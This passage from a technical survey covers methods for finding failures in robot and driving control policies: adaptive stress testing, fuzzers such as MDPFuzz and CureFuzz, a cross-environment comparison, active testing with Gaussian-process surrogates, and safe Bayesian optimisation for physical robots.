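The learner did better on the multi-lane road, where there are more ways to cause a crash, and much worse in the convoy. Chang and colleagues suggest that the template suited the convoy particularly well. If so, the simpler method did better there partly because someone had built knowledge of driving into it. The simpler method was also faster, and at these speeds it would find about ten times as many failures per hour as the learner in the convoy and 2.5 times as many on the multi-lane road. But the learner's multi-lane crashes scored higher for severity, so the count alone understates its value there.

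### Failures that no policy could avoid

Severe enough disturbances can make any policy fail, so a failure is weak evidence of a flaw in the policy unless the test is valid. Lee and colleagues built a check for this into a second version of AST, which runs two simulators from the same random seeds, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline. It rewards the learner when the system under test fails and the baseline does not.

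They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. The search returned 27,000 runs from 2,700 encounters. In 28 of them, ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not, which suggests that those near-collisions were avoidable. With the roles of the two systems reversed, there were 39 such runs. But once the systems give different instructions, the same seeds can produce different disturbances, so TCAS may sometimes have faced easier conditions.

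Warner and colleagues had no baseline in their search and used a physical limit instead. They classed a collision as unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared to prevent it. They classed four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner. On average, though, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The truck might have avoided some of the four by braking slightly earlier, unless the car had only just entered its path.

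In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) ask how aggressive a tester should be. For each tester, they look for a set of starting states from which the robot almost always stays safe. By the same formula as for a clean test record, 917 runs without an exit are needed to show that at most 1% of runs leave this set, with a one in 10,000 chance of error. They call one tester more aggressive than another if its safe set lies entirely inside the other's, so a robot that is safe against the first is also safe against the second.

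By this definition, stronger disturbances do not always make a tester more aggressive. Weng and colleagues pushed a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, while it walked under two controllers, one of which was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In one state, the trained controller withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell after a push of 10. It was also especially weak against pushes from behind and to the left. A tester that concentrated on those pushes would find this controller's failures quickly but be less efficient against the other one.

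A tester with a higher failure rate can still miss failures that another tester finds. Weng and colleagues used five testers on simulated cars, and a learned one caused the most failures overall. From one starting position, though, it cut in and braked too early, and the car behind stopped safely. From the same position, a hand-written tester waited longer before cutting in and braking, and caused a collision.

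The tester needs limits that leave a competent policy some chance of success. A tester that could crash every car from every starting state would have an empty safe set and so be as aggressive as possible, but it could not distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Weng and colleagues, for example, barred three of their testers, including the learned one, from cutting in with a gap of two metres or less, a rule that makes sense only for vehicles.

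## Do search methods keep their advantage across environments?

Most of the experiments so far were run by the people who invented the method being tested, on tasks they chose. Such experiments can show that failures follow a pattern in one environment, but the same search method may do no better than random testing in another. Kang and colleagues ran a fairer check on fuzzing, a family of search methods. They compared five fuzzing methods with random testing in the same three environments under the same conditions.

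Fuzzing started in ordinary software testing, where the tester feeds a program many slightly altered inputs until it crashes. A fuzzer for policies alters scenarios:

1. Draw random scenarios, run the policy on each and put them in a pool.
2. Pick a scenario from the pool, favouring the most promising.
3. Mutate it, for example by moving another car half a metre.
4. Run the policy on the new scenario. If the policy fails, record the failure. If it passes but the run looks promising, add the scenario to the pool.
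5. Return to step 2.

The methods differ mainly in what counts as promising.

### What guides each search

In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) described the first black-box fuzzer for trained policies. They alter only the starting scenario, and they count only events such as collisions and falls as failures, because a policy often recovers from a bad decision. When they forced a driving policy to steer hard to one side in one frame out of 100, it did not crash in any of 1,000 runs. When they did this in half the frames, it crashed in only 11.5% of runs.

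MDPFuzz picks scenarios by their sensitivity, which is the change in total reward after a small change to the scenario. Suppose a small change lowers the reward from 300 to 295 in one scenario and from 300 to 180 in another. The sensitivities are 5 and 120, so MDPFuzz picks the more sensitive scenario 24 times as often. It keeps a mutated scenario if the reward has fallen or if the run passed through unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, it estimates the probability density of the whole sequence of states s_0, s_1 and so on:

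density = p(s_0) × Π p(s_t, s_(t+1)) / p(s_t).

It fits the densities p to earlier runs and treats a sequence as unfamiliar if the result is below a threshold such as 0.01. Testers call this coverage guidance, by analogy with measuring how much of a program's code a set of tests covers.

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, use a cheaper measure of novelty in their fuzzer, CureFuzz. One neural network has fixed random weights, so its outputs are arbitrary. Another network learns to imitate those outputs on the states seen so far. It imitates them well in familiar states and badly in new ones, so its average error, i, measures how new a run is. CureFuzz picks scenarios in proportion to

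e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd,

where r is the total reward, d is how far a small change to the scenario moves the final state, and the tester sets α, β and γ.

SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping a rollout early if the states so far look too much like those of earlier runs.

Quality-diversity search, which Mazouni and colleagues adapted to policy testing, sorts rollouts by how the policy behaved. For a lunar lander, they use its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. These two numbers place the rollout in a cell of a 50-by-50 grid, and each cell keeps the scenario with the lowest reward. Testers have to choose the numbers for each application, and their choice can greatly affect the results. On a walking robot, a variant that searches only for new behaviour found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of numbers and about 20% fewer with another. The grid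 version was steadier and beat random testing with every pair they tried.

*Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (2023) uses a diffusion model to generate scenarios. The model first learns what normal scenarios look like, and further training rewards it for scenarios where the run ends in an unfamiliar state.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, the search mentioned earlier that recombines recorded episodes. A learned classifier predicts which of the new episodes contain a failure. To make classification easier, STARLA treats two states as the same if the policy's estimated value for every possible action, rounded up to a multiple of some number, is the same in both. This requires a short list of actions, so STARLA can't test a car that can steer by any amount. The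 experiments covered only two toy tasks, and Kang and colleagues did not include STARLA in their comparison.

### Twelve hours in three environments

MountainCar is the simplest of the three environments. In it, a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over obstacles set by 15 numbers. The third environment is the CARLA traffic simulator. Kang and colleagues chose fairly reliable policies, which failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random scenarios respectively. They ran each method for 12 hours and repeated every run five times. They discarded any crash in a scenario that a stronger policy could not handle either.

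The table gives the average number of unique crashes. Two crashes count as different if their starting scenarios or paths differ, so many of the crashes counted may be nearly identical.

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Standard deviation on CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 160 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 7 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 133 |
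| Diffusion generator | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 18 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 52 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 58 |

MDPFuzz came first in every environment, and the study's statistical tests put it ahead overall. On the two simpler tasks, random testing beat the other four methods, three of them by a factor of more than four.

Random testing fell to fourth place on CARLA, but the results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain. MDPFuzz leads random testing by 134 crashes, and its average over five runs has a standard error of about 72. This suggests an advantage, but five runs are too few to rule out luck. Quality-diversity search leads random testing by 38 crashes, with a standard error of about 60. The diffusion generator leads by only 31, but its lead is the best supported because its results hardly changed between runs.

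### Faster rollouts or better choices?

A method can find more crashes in 12 hours by running more scenarios or by choosing better ones. Kang and colleagues attribute the success of MDPFuzz largely to its speed. Speed helps explain its lead over the slower fuzzers, but not over random testing, which ran more rollouts in all three environments and still found fewer crashes. The number of crashes per 1,000 rollouts measures how well a method chooses scenarios, regardless of its speed.

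| | Rollouts on BipedalWalker | Crashes per 1,000, MountainCar | Crashes per 1,000, BipedalWalker | Crashes per 1,000, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 9 | 18 | 66 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 13 | 33 | 152 |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 12 | 56 | 90 |
| Diffusion generator | 100,906 | 5 | 10 | 79 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 12 | 11 | 63 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 12 | 13 | 38 |

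On BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search chose by far the best tests, but it finished behind random testing because it ran less than a third as many rollouts. If each rollout had taken a minute, the time spent choosing tests would hardly have mattered, and quality-diversity search would probably have won. CARLA is closer to that situation, since a rollout there took about 18 seconds and every method completed between 1,900 and 2,400 of them.

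Some of the low counts have little to do with how well a method guides its search. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz delete scenarios from the pool during a run, and both ran out within four hours on MountainCar and within eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, the same as the number of scenarios it started with. It may have recorded one crash per starting scenario and then moved on.

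### MDPFuzz without its main feature

He et al., who developed CureFuzz, got the opposite ranking. In 12 hours on BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found 658 crashes and MDPFuzz found 126. He et al. did not compare either method with random testing. By their timings, MDPFuzz's calculations took nearly 90 times as long as CureFuzz's on this task.

Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, had found several bugs in the original. In a game where three agents have to avoid one another, the program put the end of each run into the pool instead of the start. On BipedalWalker, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. Pang and colleagues had reported that coverage guidance helped find more failures, but the published code included a version without coverage guidance only for BipedalWalker. That version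 still ran the coverage calculations, which needlessly slowed it down.

After the replicators fixed the bugs, the version without coverage found more failures in three of the four original tasks. They then rewrote both versions from scratch and ran them on seven tasks, with 5,000 rollouts each. The version without coverage found at least as many failures on every task, including 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on an aircraft collision avoidance task. The replicators also tried 20 combinations of settings and found none that justified the coverage calculations.

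The density formula may be part of the problem. It multiplies a factor for every step, so small errors compound. Over 300 steps, factors of 1.1 give a density of about 2.6 × 10¹², while factors of 0.9 give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw that most values were close to zero or extremely large, which makes the density a poor measure of how unusual a run is.

Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. They only matched it on the lunar lander, where the policy failed about 0.5% of the time, the lowest failure rate in the study. Those failures lay in dense patches, which a fuzzer should be good at finding, and the replicators did not establish why it did no better than random testing. The six wins are not entirely certain either, because in a separate experiment on one of those tasks, a taxi on a grid, Mazouni and colleagues had found 27% fewer failures with MDPFuzz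 than with random testing.

The feature that seems to work is therefore the simplest one, which is to keep mutating scenarios where the reward is sensitive or falling.

### More crashes, but of the same kind

Kang and colleagues also grouped the crashes by how the policy moved and counted the groups. On MountainCar, every method found two groups. On the other tasks, the ranking of the methods reversed.

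| Average number of groups | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Random testing | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Diffusion generator | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The three methods that found the widest variety of crashes on BipedalWalker found the narrowest on CARLA, although several of the CARLA averages varied widely between runs. MDPFuzz's 291 CARLA crashes fell into only two groups, so an engineer might learn more from the 157 that random testing found. Grouping the crashes by scenario instead of by movement gives a different ranking, with CureFuzz first on CARLA and SeqDivFuzz first on the other two environments.

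The different methods reached crashes from starting scenarios that barely overlapped. Kang and colleagues take this as a reason to combine methods, which seems sensible. But two runs of the same method might overlap just as little, since each run mutates scenarios at random. Comparing repeated runs of the same method would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of method.

Retraining provides better evidence that the methods find different weaknesses. When the researchers retrained the BipedalWalker policy on crashes from quality-diversity search, repeating that search found 42% fewer crashes, but random testing found 15% more than before and MDPFuzz found 31% more. Only retraining on crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, made the policy more robust against all six methods.

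The crashes did look alike just before they happened. The researchers trained a classifier on crashes from one method at a time to recognise the last 25 steps before a crash. On runs from the other methods, it was at least 93% accurate, compared with about 70% for always answering "no crash". This is useful for monitoring a robot as it walks, but it does not help a tester who has to choose the scenario before the run starts.

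### What a guess about difficulty is worth

Lin and colleagues' Priority Random Testing starts with the values a person considers hardest and does not use test results to choose the next scenario. It is therefore a useful measure of what a little domain knowledge can achieve without active testing.

For each setting, the program looks for the value farthest from those already tested. If a setting runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8, the point midway between them is 0.25 from the nearest test, but 0 is 0.3 away, so the next test uses a value close to 0. The program then takes the earlier tests with similar values of that setting and uses them to choose a value for another setting in the same way, until the scenario is complete. This method favours the extremes of each range. If the tester thinks the middle is hardest, they can use a simple formula to swap the middle and the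 ends.

Lin and colleagues measured the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repeats. Their policies failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random scenarios, much less often than those of Kang and colleagues.

| Tests to first failure | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
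| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion generator | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

The human guess cut the number of tests by a factor of 2.4 to 7.8 compared with random testing. On the humanoid, its leads over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search could be due to chance.

The fuzzers did well only where the reward could guide them towards failures. In Mountain Car, the reward falls gradually around the failing scenarios, and random testing needed 23 times as many tests as MDPFuzz. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns 500 points, so the reward doesn't show how close a run came to failing. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz needed more than four times as many tests as random testing there.

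Even the Mountain Car result is weaker than it looks, because the counts for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz appear to leave out the 2,000 passing random scenarios that Lin and colleagues gave each method to fill its pool. At that policy's failure rate, running 2,000 random scenarios has about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure before the fuzzer starts.

This experiment used little domain knowledge. For Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the humanoid, Lin and colleagues guessed that the extremes of each range are hardest. The program tries those first by default, so a tester who knew nothing about these environments would have run the same kind of tests. Only Mountain Car required a specific judgement, and it was slightly off. They expected trouble when the car started at rest at position −0.5, but the failures clustered around −0.3. The comparison included no other method that spreads its tests evenly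 without favouring the extremes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the guess and how much from the even coverage.

Testing extreme values also becomes less useful as the number of settings grows. Two settings have only four combinations of extreme values, while the humanoid's 47 settings have about 140 trillion, which may be why the gain was smallest there.

### How much of the pattern carries over

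In the 12-hour comparison, MDPFuzz and quality-diversity search produced 1.3 to 3.1 times as many crashes per rollout as random testing across the three environments. This supports the third premise, that failures follow patterns. Given how often these policies failed, a perfect search would have produced 14 to 91 times as many, so the searches exploited only a small part of whatever pattern there was.

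A search method's advantage over random testing does not stay the same size, even between two versions of the same task. In Kang and colleagues' MountainCar experiment, MDPFuzz found 2% more crashes than random testing in 12 hours. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, it reached its first failure 23 times sooner than random testing. Besides using a different measure, Kang and colleagues varied only the car's starting position and tested a policy that failed about 20 times as often as Lin and colleagues' policy.

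Three environments are also too few to show why a method does well in one and badly in another. CARLA differs from BipedalWalker in policy, simulator speed, number of settings and failure rate, and any of these could have changed the ranking. Two of the three environments are toy tasks, and none involves a robot arm. The comparison leaves out methods that learn from the training log, such as DreamTest. Since every policy failed at least once in 100 random scenarios, the comparison also provides no evidence about rare failures, which are the ones testers most need active testing to find.

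Kang and colleagues add that many of these fuzzers are hard to move to a new application. Different observations, actions and failure tests often require redesigning or retuning the fuzzer, which weakens the claim that these methods are domain-agnostic.

Matching the number of rollouts in a 12-hour simulated fuzzing run is impractical on hardware. In simulation, random testing completed 444,764 BipedalWalker rollouts in 12 hours, or about ten per second. The robot arm that Liao and colleagues tested needed about a minute per trial, so it would complete 720 trials in 12 hours and need ten months of continuous testing to match the simulated total. Filling a pool with 2,000 scenarios would alone take 33 hours, and MDPFuzz runs each scenario in its pool a second time to measure sensitivity.

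## Testing physical robots with few trials

The fourth premise is that testers can collect enough data to learn where a policy fails. They often can in simulation, but every trial on a physical robot takes time and wears it a little, and some trials may break it.

### What one trial costs

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating OpenVLA, a general-purpose policy for robot arms, against its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour, or roughly 2.4 minutes per rollout. People spent that time rearranging objects, running the policies and recording the results.

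AutoEval automates most of this work with learned models. One model, trained on about 1,000 images, detects whether the policy succeeded. A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, resets the scene. The arm has to stay inside a fixed workspace, and a program restarts any motor that fails. The system runs about 500 trials in 24 hours and needs human help about three times a day. It saves more labour than time, since the operator in the study by Liao and colleagues needed about a minute per trial and could have run 480 trials in an eight-hour day.

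AutoEval suits random testing better than active testing. Its reset policy returns the scene to some ordinary starting state, but active testing needs the particular state that the acquisition rule selects, such as one with the block four inches from the left edge. Failed trials are also harder to reset than successful ones because the policy being tested can leave the scene in almost any condition. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) presents a system that determines how to reset the scene from wherever that policy stopped.

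Repeated trials can also change the robot. *Learning Dynamic Tasks on a Large-scale Soft Robot* (2024) describes a robot whose resting shape drifts within minutes if it holds one position. Each evaluation takes hours of human time, and after a long series of them the robot might no longer behave as it did in the first trial.

Even 500 trials a day would be far too few to find rare failures by random testing. If a policy failed once in 110,000 rollouts, like the median simulated humanoid, it would run for 220 days between failures on average.

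### Choosing the next trial

Active testing on hardware usually begins with a few random trials. The tester then fits a surrogate model to the results, runs the untested scenario that the acquisition rule scores highest, and refits the surrogate after each trial.

Engineers use almost the same loop, called Bayesian optimisation, to find good controller settings. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did this on real machines. All but one used a Gaussian process as the surrogate.

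A Gaussian process predicts a score for every scenario and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), the formula introduced earlier for how closely the results in two scenarios should agree. After t trials with scores y, the prediction for scenario x has mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested scenario, K is the table of kernel values among the tested scenarios, I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the variance of the noise in a single score. The mean is a weighted sum of the scores so far, each measured relative to an average. The variance starts at k(x, x) and shrinks as the tester runs trials near x.

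Suppose a tester can place a block at five positions spaced three inches apart along a line. Before any trial, the score at each position has a variance of 1. Repeated trials at the same position always give the same score, and the kernel is exp(−d²/ℓ²), where d is the distance between two positions and ℓ is six inches. The first trial, at one end of the line, gives a score one point below average.

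| Distance from the tested position | 3 inches | 6 inches | 9 inches | 12 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, relative to average | −0.78 | −0.37 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Variance of the prediction | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Total variance left after a trial here | 2.01 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 1.50 |

The simplest rule is to run the scenario with the greatest uncertainty, which is the one at the far end of the line. The integrated-variance rule is to run the trial that would leave the least variance across all the scenarios. That trial is at nine inches, where there are untested neighbours on both sides, and it leaves a third less variance than the trial at the far end.

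The variance formula depends on which scenarios were tested, but not on their scores. The scores affect the next choice only because the program uses them to re-estimate the kernel parameter ℓ after each trial. If the kernel never changed, a tester could use either rule to plan all the trials in advance, and the method would not count as active testing. Even with re-estimation, neither rule favors scenarios where the policy does badly.

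A third kind of rule measures information gain. Suppose the surrogate is a group of neural networks trained on the same results, each of which predicts a chance of failure q for scenario x. The gain from testing x is

gain(x) = H(average q) − average H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 when q is 50%. If every network predicts 50% for a scenario, the gain is zero, since a trial would not help identify which network is right. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits. The greatest-uncertainty rule would rank the two scenarios equally, while this rule, known as BALD, would select the second. A related rule, EPIG, estimates how much a trial would improve the prediction for another scenario drawn at random.

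### Mapping a robot arm in 100 trials

Liao and colleagues compared these rules on a real robot arm. They first ran all 2,331 valid combinations of settings across three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright and putting a block in a pot. This showed them how the policy performed on every combination, which a tester would not ordinarily know. They then simulated active and random testing by drawing from these recorded results. Each simulated test was limited to 100 trials, about an eighth of the combinations for a task, and the first 30 trials of each active test were random.

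Active testing typically matched random testing's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. It saved 50 to 65 trials when judged by how well the surrogate predicted the whole range of likely scores, including its own uncertainty. Its results also varied less between repetitions, which matters to a tester who can run only one. The information-gain rule with a group of four networks did best overall.

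At a minute per trial, an operator would need another 20 to 40 minutes of testing to get the same gain in accuracy. On a robot that needs two hours per trial, this would take one to two working weeks.

The experiment may overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. Liao and colleagues needed the complete map to identify the best combination of surrogate and rule, and a tester with a new robot would have to guess. Their replay also returns the same score every time a scenario is repeated. They report that the policy behaved consistently in repeated trials, but each result would be less informative for a less predictable policy.

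The map was less useful for repairing the policy than observed failures were. In a follow-up, the researchers recorded extra demonstrations either at failures they had observed or at scenarios where the surrogate confidently predicted failure. On the cup task, which has a maximum score of 3, demonstrations at observed failures raised the average score by 0.61, compared with 0.45 for predicted ones, so the scenarios predicted to be worst were apparently not the most useful for training.

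### Many tasks, many policies and the cost of switching

The cost of a trial depends on the one before it. Moving a block takes seconds, while raising the table or bringing in another robot takes much longer. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, build this into the acquisition rule:

score = information gain / (λ × switching cost + 1),

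where λ sets how much the tester cares about cost. With λ at 1, suppose another trial of the current task offers 0.3 bits. A new task offers 0.5 bits at a switching cost of 1, and a different robot offers 0.9 bits at a cost of 3. The scores are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, so the tester stays with the current task until its information gain falls below 0.25.

Anwar and colleagues apply the rule to tables of policies and tasks in which most cells are empty. The surrogate fills the gaps using the similarity between tasks' written descriptions, since a policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. Standard language models put too much weight on nouns, so "open the drawer" comes out closer to "close the drawer" than to "open the cupboard". They therefore combine the verb, weighted 0.8, with the whole description, weighted 0.2.

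The researchers replayed two published evaluations rather than running new trials on physical robots. One covered five policies on 81 tasks and the other four policies on 29. They also added simulated tests of up to 11 policies on 50 tasks. Choosing trials by information gain gave more accurate estimates of each policy's average performance on each task than choosing at random, often at a lower cost, but it was only marginally better for predicting the full spread of results. Task descriptions helped, but less than task representations fitted to all the results in advance, perhaps because the descriptions leave out where the objects are.

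Their cost model assigns the same cost to every trial of a task, whether it succeeds or fails, although, as they point out, someone has to clean up when a robot spills milk. If failures cost more than successes, a rule that selects trials likely to fail will use up its budget in fewer trials than the model predicts.

Many of the policies in these studies learned by imitating human demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. Liao and colleagues, for example, adapted a general-purpose policy with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. A black-box tester can ignore this difference, because the surrogate uses only scenarios and scores, and the formulas above don't depend on how the policy was trained. The number of trials saved may still differ. Imitation policies tend to do worse in scenarios further from their demonstrations, which gives the surrogate a fairly regular pattern to learn,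 while the failures of a policy trained by reinforcement learning may be less regular.

An earlier system, described in Google DeepMind's *Active offline policy selection* (2022), did work with reinforcement learning. It chooses the best of several policies trained on recorded data. It starts with an off-policy estimate of each policy's performance and links the policies through a Gaussian process, which assumes that policies that take similar actions get similar rewards. A trial of one policy therefore also gives information about the others. For the next trial, the system picks a policy with a high predicted score and high uncertainty. On a real robot, it found a nearly optimal policy among 20 in the time it would normally take to evaluate two.

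Testers can also save trials by choosing when to stop. A tester who compares policies by checking the results after every trial and stopping at the first apparent winner will be wrong too often. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses statistical tests that remain valid however often the tester checks the results. These tests needed up to 70% fewer trials than a batch of fixed size, and they separated the policies faster with graded scores than with pass-or-fail results.

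### Why the savings are smaller than in simulation

| | Aim | Data before the first trial | Reduction in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, simulated humanoid | Find one fall | Nearly 300,000 training episodes | 3,100-fold |
| Google DeepMind, real robot | Pick the best of 20 policies | A recorded dataset | About 10-fold |
| *Beyond Binary Success* | Compare policies | None | Up to 3.3-fold |
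| Liao and colleagues, real arm | Map performance | None | 1.25- to 1.7-fold |

The failure rate accounts for much of the gap. If a policy fails with probability p per trial, random testing needs 1/p trials on average to find a failure. Even a perfect search needs one trial, so it can reduce the number of trials by at most a factor of 1/p. This limit is 110,000 for the humanoid but three for an arm that fails one trial in three, where a perfect acquisition rule would save two trials on average.

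Active testing can save even fewer trials when the goal is to map the scenario space, because a map needs results from all over the space and a random trial almost always adds something. The savings are much larger when the goal is to find very rare failures, since nearly every random trial is then a pass that the tester expected and could have skipped.

The third difference is the amount of data available before testing. The humanoid's failure predictor learned from the training record. Liao and colleagues had no such record, and at 500 trials a day, collecting as many episodes on a physical robot would take about 600 days.

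The fourth premise therefore holds for mapping the failures of a policy that fails fairly often, where 100 trials are enough to build a useful surrogate. It does not hold for finding rare failures if the only data come from the robot itself, because all 100 trials would probably be passes. The tester then needs a training record, a graded score or simulator results.

### When a failure can break the robot

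A robot arm can start another trial after dropping a block, but a full-size humanoid may be too damaged to continue after a fall. *SafeFall* (2025) describes the damage to sensors, motors and structure as potentially catastrophic. The failed trial may also yield poor data. *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives the example of a squatting humanoid that falls or shakes violently. The trial produces no meaningful score, so someone has to decide what penalty to record instead.

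Safe Bayesian optimisation avoids such trials by running only those that a bound predicts to be safe. Engineers use it to tune controllers, but a tester could put scenarios where they put controller settings. It requires a graded safety margin, a threshold h that the margin must not fall below, and at least one scenario already known to be safe. The best-known version, SafeOpt, also uses a limit L on how fast the margin can change. If x is safe and the lower bound on its margin is l(x), then another scenario x′ is safe when

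l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose a quadruped falls when its tilt exceeds a certain angle, and the margin is the number of degrees left. After a sideways push of 20 newtons, the lower bound on the margin is 12 degrees. If each extra newton can remove at most 0.6 degrees, the tester can safely try 40 newtons. If the margin there is 6 degrees, the next limit is 50 newtons, and if it is 3 degrees at 50, the next limit is 55. The steps shrink as the pushes approach the force that would knock the robot over, which the tester never reaches.

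Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tried a version of this on a small quadrotor. They dropped L and treated a setting as safe if μ(x) − 2σ(x) was above the threshold. The search range deliberately included settings that were certain to cause a crash. In 30 flights, the method never tried a setting below the threshold, which meant performing significantly worse than the initial controller. In a second experiment, the same search without a safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting.

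That record depends on a well-chosen bound. The theory gives a multiple of σ to subtract, but it is usually so large that the search could hardly move, and calculating it requires a property of the unknown function that engineers can seldom work out. Most practitioners use 2 or 3 instead. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with the multiplier set to 2, and 2,862 runs broke the safety limit at least once. They propose a version whose safety relies on L and a limit on the measurement noise. Engineers still have to know L before the first trial, and learning it on the robot would require the trials it is meant to make safe. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating it in simulation.

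A more serious problem is that this method avoids the failures a tester wants to see. It can usefully map where the policy is safe, for example by showing that the quadruped withstands pushes of up to about 55 newtons, but it cannot show how the robot falls at 60 newtons. It also explores only the region it can reach through safe scenarios, so it would miss a second safe region separated from the first by a dangerous one.

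It also doesn't protect the robot from isolated failures. The walking controller that Weng and colleagues tested withstood a push of 20 newtons but fell after a push of 10 newtons. A search that began at 20 would class 10 as safe unless L allowed for such an abrupt change, and an L that large might rule out nearly every new trial. Random failures cause a similar problem, because a robot that falls once in 1,000 identical trials may show a comfortable safety margin in the other 999.

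### Making failures affordable

A tester can budget for failures that cost money but do not end the programme. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that allow a limited number of failures, and others that stop a run early and use the data from before the crash. When a crash means only an unsuccessful run, Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods that tolerate some crashes, because this allows bolder exploration. Such methods suit a search for failures much better than SafeOpt does.

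A tester can also end the run before the damage occurs. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds a humanoid on a treadmill while it learns to walk. The system records a failure when the humanoid's body pitches too far or pulls too hard on the arm, and the arm then lifts the robot back into position. This makes trials repeatable with little human help, but it changes what counts as a failure. The fall rate is

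P(fall) = P(tilt passes the limit) × P(fall, given that it does),

and a stopped run says nothing about the second factor. If 5% of runs pass the limit, the fall rate could be 0.5% or 4.5%, depending on how often the policy would have recovered. One solution is to let a random sample continue. Out of 2,000 runs, 100 would pass the limit, and letting 20 of them continue would cause about two falls instead of ten if the policy usually recovers. The resulting estimate would be rough, but the tester would at least have some evidence of recovery.

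The support can also affect the result. In *Robot Trains Robot*, the arm gradually sinks during training until it carries almost none of the humanoid's weight. A test needs a tether that is slack from the start, because a taut one may hold up a robot that would otherwise have fallen.

*SafeFall* lets the robot fall, but in a way that protects its most fragile parts. When one network detects signs of an unavoidable fall, a separate protective policy takes over. On a full-size Unitree G1 humanoid, this reduced the damage compared with unprotected falls, including when a rope tripped the robot as it ran at 3 metres per second. The advantage over stopping a test at a fixed tilt is that the protective policy should not interrupt recoverable stumbles. If it takes over too soon, however, the test will count some recoverable stumbles as failures.

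Lower speed also reduces the damage, since halving the speed quarters the collision energy. But the results apply to full speed only if the policy fails in similar ways at both speeds. In the earlier racing example, the slower versions of the policy crashed on the long straights only a tenth as often as the final one. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat flying speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so results at one speed help predict results at another, but they assume that the engineer already knows a safe setting for every speed they try.

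Some failures may be predictable without a risky trial. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) takes camera images from normal trials and uses an image generator to change the lighting, add a person or alter the table. It then scores how unusual each edited image is, based on the policy's internal representation of the image. It sets a threshold so that the share of normal images scoring above it matches the policy's normal failure rate. The predicted failure rate under a new condition is the share of edited images for that condition that score above the threshold.

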